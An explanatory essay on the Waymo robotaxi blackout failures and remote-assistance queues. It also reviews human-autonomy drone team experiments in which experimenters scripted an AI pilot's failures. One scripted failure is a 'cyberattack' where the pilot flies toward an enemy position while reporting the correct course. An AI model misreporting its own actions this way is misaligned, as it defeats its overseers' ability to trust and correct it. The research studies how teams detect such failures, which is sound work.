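Hardly anyone would notice an increase in requests until they passed 120 a minute. Above that rate, delays would grow every minute. This may be why Waymo saw few problems for several hours and then many at about 17:00. The assistants' spare capacity was the fleet's margin, as the four hours of stored flight data were for NATS in 2023, and while it lasted the cars showed little outward sign of trouble.

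The delays also continue after the surge ends. If requests fall back to 100 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 20 a minute and takes another half hour to clear.

The formula overstates the wait, because cars send no new requests while they are waiting. With this correction, the wait in the example would level off at about four minutes. But if every car has to wait for its reply, more than a quarter of the cars in the blackout would then be standing still at any given time.

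The formula also leaves out the effect of stopped cars on one another. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He speculated that sorting requests poorly could cause even longer delays than a shortage of staff. For example, if assistants answer requests in order of arrival, they may release a car that still can't move because the car in front of it is waiting for help 300 places further down the queue. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a triage system.

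### Hundreds of cars, one cause

Basing staffing on past averages works well when the cars' problems are unrelated. With an average of 100 unrelated requests a minute, chance alone would push the number above 120 in only about 2% of minutes, and a quieter minute would soon make up for it. A blackout gives many cars the same problem at once, so past averages are no longer a reliable basis for staffing.

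Each car had a roughly correct situational model of its own intersection. The light was dark, and the rule for a four-way stop applied. What the cars lacked was a model of the blackout as a whole. Waymo's staff knew about the power cut by 15:00 at the latest, when it affected their own buildings, but the software at each intersection still treated the dark light as a local puzzle. (Waymo's later decision to send cars information about regional outages implies that they did not have enough of it that day.)

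The assistants were not well placed to supply it, because each handled one car's request at a time from a shared pool, and each answer applied only to that car. A person who received reports of dark traffic lights from a hundred cars within a few minutes would quickly conclude that the whole district had lost power, and could answer all of them at once.

For the joint system of cars and assistants, this was an unexpected state in the sense used here, because Waymo had not prepared for so many cars needing confirmation at once. It had designed its software to handle dark traffic lights and had found that the confirmation checks worked in smaller outages. Waymo called the event a "novel challenge". The city objects that widespread power failures and earthquakes are certain to happen, and Smith calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable. Both are describing the blackout, which anyone could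 have foreseen, rather than the number of cars that needed confirmation together.

The hotline had already been slow during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when city dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. In December it slowed down again, which delayed the city's attempts to report stuck cars. Waymo attributed the slowdown to the same surge in requests that delayed the assistants' answers to the cars.

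The handover from software to people failed because too few people were free to respond, even though the cars detected their uncertainty and requested help in time. In the French grid competition, by contrast, agents often sent their alarms too late. When help is delayed, what a car does while it waits becomes very important. Smith writes that a car arguably belongs at level 3 of the car industry's scale of automation if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. Waymo places its cars at level 4, where the system should manage failures and stop safely without human help.

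Waymo's cars can drive on to a safe place and pull over if they lose their connection to the assistants. But a long queue of requests does not break the connection, and some cars just waited. A time limit might have helped. If cars had looked for a place to pull over after a minute without a reply, their passengers would have been late, but fewer cars would have blocked intersections.

### The fixes and what they give up

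By the end of January, Waymo had made two changes to address the surge in requests. An internal alert now warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the March hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

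In the invented example, an alert after five minutes would reach managers when 150 requests were waiting and the delay was 75 seconds. They could then call in more staff or stop accepting rides while traffic was still moving. Marking the region would do more, because if the 750 cars went back to one request every 30 minutes, the total would fall to 100 requests a minute and the staff could clear the backlog without extra help.

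The second fix also gives the cars a shared model of the blackout, which they had lacked. But it removes a human check at the intersections where traffic is least orderly. Suppose an assistant's confirmation prevents one unsafe move in every 1,000 crossings at dark signals. Without it, the cars would make about seven more unsafe moves in a day with 7,000 such crossings. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the check hardly justifies the traffic jams it can cause. Outsiders don't know the rate, though Waymo may.

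A regional marking could also be wrong for a particular intersection. A light in the marked region might be working but look dark to the car because of low sun or a truck. Normally the car might ask an assistant, but if the marking makes a dark light seem likely, the car could enter as if at a four-way stop while the cross traffic has a green light. A careful design would require stronger evidence at such intersections, but context that helps in most cases can make a rare mistake more likely. Because Waymo sends the marking to many cars, a mistake in it could also affect all of them.

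The alert, as Waymo described it to the commission, responds only to requests about traffic signals that don't work. After an earthquake, the cars might send thousands of requests about rubble, closed streets and people in the road. An alert based on the total number of requests, or on the waiting time, would cover more kinds of emergency. The city had such emergencies in mind when it asked the commission to require emergency plans that suit the size of each fleet, and to have companies test those plans with public agencies in discussion exercises and, where the agencies want it, on the road.

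It would be worse if the phone network failed along with the power, because neither requests nor regional markings could get through. The cars would have to pull over without remote help, possibly hundreds at once and on streets the city needed for an evacuation.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Losing the human check would matter less if the assistants often made mistakes, and one such mistake has come to light. At about 7:55 on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB investigators established from video that an empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped correctly. The car then sent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

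Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did. The investigators have not yet determined the cause, and they later began looking into another passing in Austin on 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports. Waymo had already announced a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 cars after similar incidents.

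Markey's office cites the January case to dispute the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The case does weaken that assurance, at least for questions of fact. If an assistant suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the software can check the suggestion against the sensor data. But when the software requests help in telling whether a bus has its signals on, it does so because the sensor data are unclear, which leaves it little basis for rejecting the answer.

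Bayes' rule shows how strong the pull of an answer can be. Suppose the software is 90% sure that the bus is loading children, and that assistants are right 99 times in 100. A "No" is then much more likely if the bus is not loading:

P(loading | "No") = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.08.

The software would be right to change its mind on these figures. It would still be wrong to drive on, because an 8% chance of passing a bus that is loading children is far too high when the alternative is to wait a little longer. (The figures are invented, and Waymo's software may not combine evidence in this way.)

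The senator's office also asks whether the assistant lacked a US driver's license or saw outdated video. Overseas staffing, the office's main worry, can't explain this case because the assistant was in Michigan. We can't infer the error rate from one wrong answer, but it shows that asking a person is not a safe default in itself, and that a remote assistant's mistake can override the car's correct assessment.

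### California's response

San Francisco asked the California Public Utilities Commission to make disaster planning an early priority and to reject the companies' claims that data on stops are confidential. The commission has not done so yet. On 4 September 2026 it issued a proposed decision, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which it will vote on in October at the earliest. It covers exemptions, suspended permits, airports, new types of vehicle and public maps of where the cars may drive. It contains no rules on stalled cars or emergency plans, but it leaves the proceeding open.

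Three weeks earlier, the commission had approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo planned to grow gradually. A larger fleet needn't be more fragile if staffing and software keep pace, but the city can't check whether they do while the number of assistants per car is secret.

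State law already addresses the emergency services' complaints. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, since 1 July 2026 companies have had to maintain a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and fit each driverless car with a device that lets nearby officials talk to a remote human operator. Waymo already had a hotline in December 2025, so the benefit depends on how quickly someone answers.

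Another new law, SB 1246, may give companies a reason to answer faster. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the law allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028. The car near the fire on 20 December delayed a fire crew and was still in the way ten minutes after the dispatcher's first call, but ten minutes would be well within the limit.

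### Closed lanes and police hand signals

Waymo's cars later had trouble with a different kind of temporary change to the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which permits driverless cars to use public roads, banned them from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents that led to the ban. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the incidents at the construction site had caused no injuries or collisions.

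Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted them in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. An earlier recall had dealt with cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

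On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed them by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, although another report gave 3,871. Both recalls were software updates, so the cars stayed in service on other roads. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the remedy for closed lanes was still in development.

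The recall over hand signals is relevant to the blackout fix because police had to direct traffic at some intersections when the lights failed in December. A regional marking can indicate that the lights are out, but not that an officer is directing traffic at the next intersection. If the car no longer requests confirmation there, it has to recognize the officer by itself. There is no evidence that the blackout update caused the fault behind the recall, but the update made it more important for cars to recognize officers correctly.

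Closed lanes, like the blackout, are partly a problem of shared information. If a road crew or the first car to meet a closure reported it, Waymo could warn the rest of the fleet. But a warning can't cover a closure that nobody has reported, or officers who decide on the spot to slow traffic. In those cases the car must detect that its information about the road is out of date. In December, cars that had judged a dark traffic light correctly still requested confirmation. But if a car classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, there is nothing to trigger a request, so having more assistants available wouldn't help.

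## Experiments with a simulated AI pilot: which teams recover from failures

In a laboratory at Arizona State University, researchers gave the same failures to dozens of teams, each consisting of two people and a supposed AI pilot, and measured how well the teams recovered. This let them compare teams with different training, whereas nobody can rerun the San Francisco blackout to see whether better-trained remote assistants would have kept the cars moving. The teams flew a simulated reconnaissance drone, which isn't critical infrastructure. But like a control-room crew, they worked from screens, each member saw only part of the situation, and they depended on a machine whose limits they had to discover.

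### A crew of three

On each 40-minute mission, the team had to photograph 11 to 20 ground targets. The navigator planned the route and knew the speed and altitude limits at each point. The pilot flew the drone. The photographer set the camera, which needed a certain speed and altitude for a good picture. The three teammates communicated only by text chat. For every target, the navigator sent the limits to the pilot, the pilot and photographer agreed on a speed and altitude, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good.

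In most of the studies, the researchers told the navigator and photographer that the pilot was a "synthetic" teammate, a computer program. Developers did build such a program, but they used ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thinking, rather than machine learning, so it is a borderline case of an AI component. It could fly the drone and chat about the task, but it had trouble interpreting ambiguous messages, which sometimes made it malfunction.

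In the failure studies, a trained experimenter in another room played the part of the software, because real software doesn't fail on cue in the same way for every team. The experimenter followed a script with a restricted vocabulary. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study. The results therefore show how people react to the experimenters' idea of a failing AI component.

| Study | Teams | Who flew the drone | What the researchers varied |
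|---|---|---|---|
| Belief study | 20 | An ordinary participant | Whether the others believed the pilot was software |
| Software study | 30 | The real software, an ordinary participant or an expert experimenter | The pilot |
| First failure study | 22 | An experimenter playing the software | The failures, over ten missions |
| Training study | 30 | An experimenter playing the software | The training, before five missions |

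*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarizes the first three studies, but it reports 20 teams in the first failure study, while other papers report 22.

### Failures on a schedule

| Failure | What happened | What the team had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer's display | The flight data disappeared | Pass on the data from another screen |
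| Pilot's display | Speed and altitude disappeared, and sometimes more | Pass on the data from another screen |
| Pilot misunderstands | It kept asking for the same information or used the wrong settings | Repeat the correct information until it understood |
| Pilot leaves early | It flew on before the photographer could take the picture | Send it back |
| Cyberattack | It flew toward an enemy position while reporting the correct course | Alert an intelligence contact outside the team |

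Teams usually had five to seven minutes to overcome a failure. From the second mission on, each mission in the first failure study contained one display failure and one pilot failure. In *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, a thesis on that study, Lematta (2019) notes that teams had seen every type of display and pilot failure by the end of the fourth mission. After that, these failures were no longer strictly unexpected. The cyberattack came only once, near the end of the last mission, so it was the best test of how teams handle something new.

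### Scoring awareness by who told whom

Researchers in the formaldehyde experiment measured situation awareness by questioning people about what they knew, while the drone researchers looked at messages. In *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments*, Gorman, Cooke and Winner (2006) asked whether every team member has to be aware of a change independently, or whether awareness can arise from the way members interact. They proposed a measure called *coordinated awareness of situations by teams*, based on who shares information with whom when something unusual happens.

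Suppose the pilot's altitude display goes blank while the photographer's still works. By this measure, the team is aware only if the photographer gets the altitude to the pilot in time. The method would have caught one of the problems at FirstEnergy in 2003, where operators had separate clues and rarely passed them on. But it could give a low score to two people who both see the problem on their own screens and respond correctly without communicating.

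In the software study, researchers used this measure when they suddenly added a new target to the mission. Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019) report in *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that teams with the software pilot scored lower than all-human teams, which they attribute to a lack of anticipation and coordination. But Demir, McNeese and Cooke report that the software teams overcame as many of these surprises as teams with an ordinary human pilot, and only teams with an expert pilot overcame more. So the difference in communication didn't clearly make the software teams worse at overcoming surprises, though they were slower at photographing targets.

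### Scoring recovery

The simplest score in the failure studies was 1 if the team got a good picture of the affected target and 0 if it didn't. A second score measured efficiency at each target. It started at 1,000 and dropped by one point for every second the drone spent within range of the target, and by another 200 if the team missed the picture.

In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023) analyzed the first failure study and the training study together. They calculated a recovery score by subtracting a team's efficiency at the target with the failure from its efficiency at the next target. The first two rows below are their examples, and the third is invented.

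| Team | Target with the failure | Next target | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly affected | 938 | 974 | 36 |
| Badly affected, then recovers | 622 | 935 | 313 |
| Poor at both | 610 | 640 | 30 |

The best and worst teams get almost the same recovery score because neither shows much recovery, so the score is useful only alongside the two efficiency scores it came from. Grimm and colleagues therefore also sorted teams by their most common pattern. They counted 29 teams that usually did well both during the failure and right after it, 9 that did poorly and then recovered, and 19 that did poorly both times. No team usually did well during the failure and poorly afterwards. These counts are only a rough guide because they add up to 57, while the two studies had 52 teams. If they are roughly right, most teams that did well after the failure had also done well during it, and about a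 third of all teams did poorly both times.

### How fast a team reorganizes

Grimm and colleagues also wanted to know when a team started to change what it was doing. Every second, the simulator recorded 39 signals about the drone, the controls and the chat. The combination of these signals at any moment is the state of the whole system. For each moment, the researchers took the previous two minutes and calculated the *entropy*,

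H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the time spent in each state. If the system was in one state for 90 seconds and another for 30, H is about 0.8. If it went through eight states for 15 seconds each, H is 3. High entropy means that the people and the equipment are doing many different things, which the researchers call *reorganization*.

They then measured how long after the failure began entropy first became unusually high, peaked, and was last unusually high. A team whose entropy rises and settles early has reorganized quickly.

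During pilot failures in the first study, teams that reorganized faster were more efficient at the affected target. The correlations for the drone's own signals were about −0.32 to −0.33, so speed accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. The training study found a stronger link in the cyberattack, where overcoming the attack correlated with the speed of the whole system's reorganization at −0.38 to −0.47. All teams changed their behavior more during failures than in routine flight, but the amount of change did not visibly differ between good and poor teams.

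These results call for caution. The first study tested 192 correlations, of which about ten would look significant by chance. Grimm and colleagues found 32, but many of them measure nearly the same thing, and some go the wrong way. In display failures, for example, teams that reorganized more slowly were slightly more likely to succeed. To time every case, the researchers defined "unusually high" entropy by comparison with the rest of the same failure. Even a team that hardly reacted has a highest point, so it is assigned a start, a peak and an end. A rise in entropy also doesn't distinguish a team that is solving the problem from one that is trying things at random.

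### Rigid, erratic and flexible teams

The main measure in another analysis was *determinism*, which is 0% if the pattern of who sends chat messages and when never repeats, and 100% if it repeats perfectly. In the software study, teams with the software pilot communicated rigidly, and teams with an ordinary human pilot communicated erratically. Teams with the expert pilot were in between, and they performed best. In one example of each kind of team, determinism was 52% with the software pilot, 34% with the ordinary human pilot and 47% with the expert pilot.

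Demir, McNeese and Cooke conclude that a team needs some stability and some flexibility, and that too much of either harms it. This is plausible, but the software study is weak evidence for it. The expert pilot knew the task well and asked for the right information at the right time, which would improve a team's results whatever effect it had on the pattern of chat messages.

The first failure study is harder to interpret. The paper reports that teams overcame more failures when they became more flexible, but it illustrates this with just two teams. The good team had a determinism of 48% and the poor team 54%, a small difference, yet the paper then calls the good team the more rigid of the two. The teams differed more clearly in how much they wrote. Every member of the good team wrote more during each failure, whereas the poor team's navigator sent nothing while the pilot was failing.

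Lematta counted messages that were new for the team in content, sender or recipient, excluding routine exchanges about targets. The best teams averaged 46 per mission, the middle teams 22 and the weakest 36. The weakest teams sent more of these messages than the middle teams but performed worse, which suggests that novelty can be a sign of confusion as well as of adaptation. However, Lematta compared only 19 teams and used a lenient test of significance.

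### The failures that teams handled worst

Teams recovered better from display failures than from pilot failures, and did worst in the cyberattack. In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap between display and pilot failures. A blank display is obvious to the person in front of it. Strange behavior by the pilot takes longer to recognize as a failure. And people may have trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little, so they let the failure continue.

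The second and third reasons apply to the cyberattack. The pilot's messages looked normal but were false, so the only sign of trouble was the drone going somewhere else. For anyone who relied on the chat, this was a silent failure, like the stalled alarm processor in Ohio.

Over the ten missions of the first failure study, teams overcame more and more display failures but fewer and fewer pilot failures. The schedule of failures was fixed, so part of this trend could reflect which failures came late. The training study introduced a new kind of equipment failure in every mission after the first, and teams got worse at handling equipment failures between the second and fourth missions, although the later failures were also more complex. Together, these results suggest that teams in the first study had learned solutions to particular display failures and may not have learned how to deal with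 unfamiliar ones.

### Training for failures

In the software study, the software pilot didn't anticipate what its teammates needed to know, and the people on its team began to behave the same way, requesting information more often than they offered it. The researchers call this influence of one member on everyone's communication *entrainment*. The training study grew out of this observation, since a good communicator might spread better habits in the same way.

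In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested this with three groups of ten teams. Every team studied slides for 30 minutes and then flew a 40-minute training mission.

In *coordination training*, the slides showed participants what information each team member had and encouraged them to share it. During the training mission, the pilot sent or requested important information after 20 seconds instead of 60, then went back to its usual script afterwards. The researchers expected this training to help with equipment failures, such as blank displays, where people have to pass on missing data quickly.

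*Trust-calibration training* was meant to help participants deal with pilot failures. They learned that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. In the training mission, the pilot responded late, and a researcher prompted them to send their message again. The control group received only the basic training.

| Measure | Coordination training | Trust-calibration training |
|---|---|---|
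| Equipment failures overcome | No clear difference from control | No clear difference from control |
| Pilot failures overcome | More than control | No clear difference from control |
| Efficiency at targets | Better than control | No clear difference from control |
| Information offered per request | Higher than both other groups | No clear difference from control |
| Trust in the pilot at the end, one question | No clear difference from control | Higher than both other groups |
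| Trust in the pilot, longer questionnaire | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Coordination training thus helped with the failures it wasn't designed for. Johnson and colleagues think teams overcame the pilot failures mostly by sending prompt messages, which they had practiced. Overcoming an equipment failure could mean sending information by a new route, for example through the navigator when the link from photographer to pilot failed, but the training had covered only the normal route. Earlier experiments with all-human teams found that disrupting the usual routine during training prepared people for new conditions. For a control room, that would mean practicing with a dead phone line or a missing display, as well as practicing good communication when everything works.

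The study shows that trust stayed steady after several failures, but not that it was calibrated, meaning that it matched what the machine can do. Teams with coordination training trusted the pilot less at the end and dealt with its failures better. But trust may have mattered little in this task, because only the pilot could steer. Participants could either keep trying to communicate with it or give up. An operator who can switch to manual control must decide when to stop relying on the software, and calibrated trust might help her more.

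With ten teams in each group, the study could have missed moderate effects. The training effects it found came from less than 90 minutes of preparation, so they are worth testing on working crews.

### Must everyone hold the same model?

Researchers who study shared mental models argue that team members coordinate well because they have the same understanding of the task and of each other, which lets them anticipate what a teammate needs without being asked. Supporters of distributed awareness reply that the knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as the right part reaches the right person. The theory of interactive team cognition, which guided the drone studies, goes further and holds that a team's thinking takes place in its members' interactions. Endsley's definition of team awareness is a middle position that doesn't require members to have identical knowledge. The National Academies'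 committee adds that it isn't enough for one member to have the information if the person who needs it doesn't.

The display failures support the distributed view. A photographer who has lost the flight data needs a few numbers from a teammate, and neither needs to know everything the other knows. In the cyberattack, one person could save the mission by noticing and reporting the wrong course, even if the other had noticed nothing.

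But the navigator must know what the photographer's job requires to offer information before anyone asks for it. Both people need a fair idea of what the pilot can understand to recover when it fails. So the team needs shared knowledge of who does what, who needs what, and where each member is likely to fail. The members' models of the current situation can differ much more than their models of the team.

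The experiments can't fully settle the matter because they scored awareness by messages and outcomes, and a successful team may have had a common model that no message revealed. *Who/What is My Teammate?* shows why it would help to measure the common model as well. In that 2021 experiment, teams of people and AI outperformed all-human teams, although their members rated their common understanding 58% lower. Teams can evidently do well without feeling that they share an understanding. However, all-AI teams did best, so the software may have been better at the task than the people, and the mixed teams' success may be weak evidence of how well they coordinated.

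### Teammate or tool?

The drone researchers call the software pilot a teammate because it has its own job, makes its own decisions, and is interdependent with the others. Besides Shneiderman's concern about losing human control, one objection is that the pilot lacked much of what people expect of a teammate. Demir, McNeese and Cooke concede that it had no concept of teamwork and little understanding of the others' tasks.

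In the belief study, the pilot was an ordinary participant in all 20 teams, but half of the teams believed the pilot was software. Those teams liked the pilot more, felt less workload and gave it more suggestions. They also planned less and were less efficient at the targets. Since the pilots were all human, the belief alone seems to have changed both how the teams worked and their results. The researchers called the software a teammate, so the study didn't quite test "teammate" against "tool".

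Entrainment is the best argument for analyzing an AI component as a member of the team. The coordination training mainly changed how one member communicated for 40 minutes, and the whole team still communicated better hours later, although the slides may explain part of the improvement. A designer who tested the pilot alone, as a tool, would have missed this. However, something that is clearly a tool can also change how operators talk to each other, as an alarm system does when it floods them with messages.

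Neither label determines who needs which information or who has the authority to act. It makes sense to include the AI when working out the flow of information, as one would for a person, but that doesn't require giving it a person's authority. In the drone task, the pilot had sole control of the aircraft, so when it failed, the people could only keep typing or call for outside help. If the navigator had been able to take over the steering, the same software with the same title might have done far less harm.

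### From students to operators, and from scripts to language models

The participants in the first failure study were students aged 18 to 36, with about an hour of training. Licensed operators know their plant and its usual faults, and many have worked with the same colleagues for years, so they would probably recognize odd behavior sooner. But long experience with a reliable system can also make a rare failure harder to believe. The drone studies can't show which effect is larger.

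A bigger limitation is that the experimenters scripted the confused pilot to understand if people repeated the correct information, so persistence was bound to work. A real AI component that has misread the situation may keep giving the same wrong answer despite repeated correction. The finding that prompt and persistent communication overcomes pilot failures may therefore hold only for software that responds to correction.

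The pilot's restricted vocabulary is clearly out of date, since the teams needed a printed sheet of phrases it would recognize. *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution* (Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a language model turns an operator's ordinary sentences into precisely formatted commands for existing autopilot software. With such a model, repeated requests from the pilot for the same altitude should be much rarer. But the paper demonstrates drone control and doesn't study recovery from failures, so it leaves open whether teams would recover better.

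Better language may not be enough, for two reasons. First, the supposed software in the belief study was actually a person and wrote like one, but its teammates still planned less. Second, the students handled the cyberattack worst, and a language model's mistakes are likely to look more like that attack than like the comprehension failures. Its messages would be fluent and relevant, but some would be false.

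To repeat the experiment with a real model, researchers would have to make the model fail at a chosen moment without scripting its words. One way is to give it an outdated map or a false altitude reading, so that it reports the wrong position because of the bad data while the navigator's screen shows the right one. The researchers could measure how long the navigator takes to question the report and record whether the model changes course when she does. They could also give half the teams a way to take over the steering, which the original participants never had.
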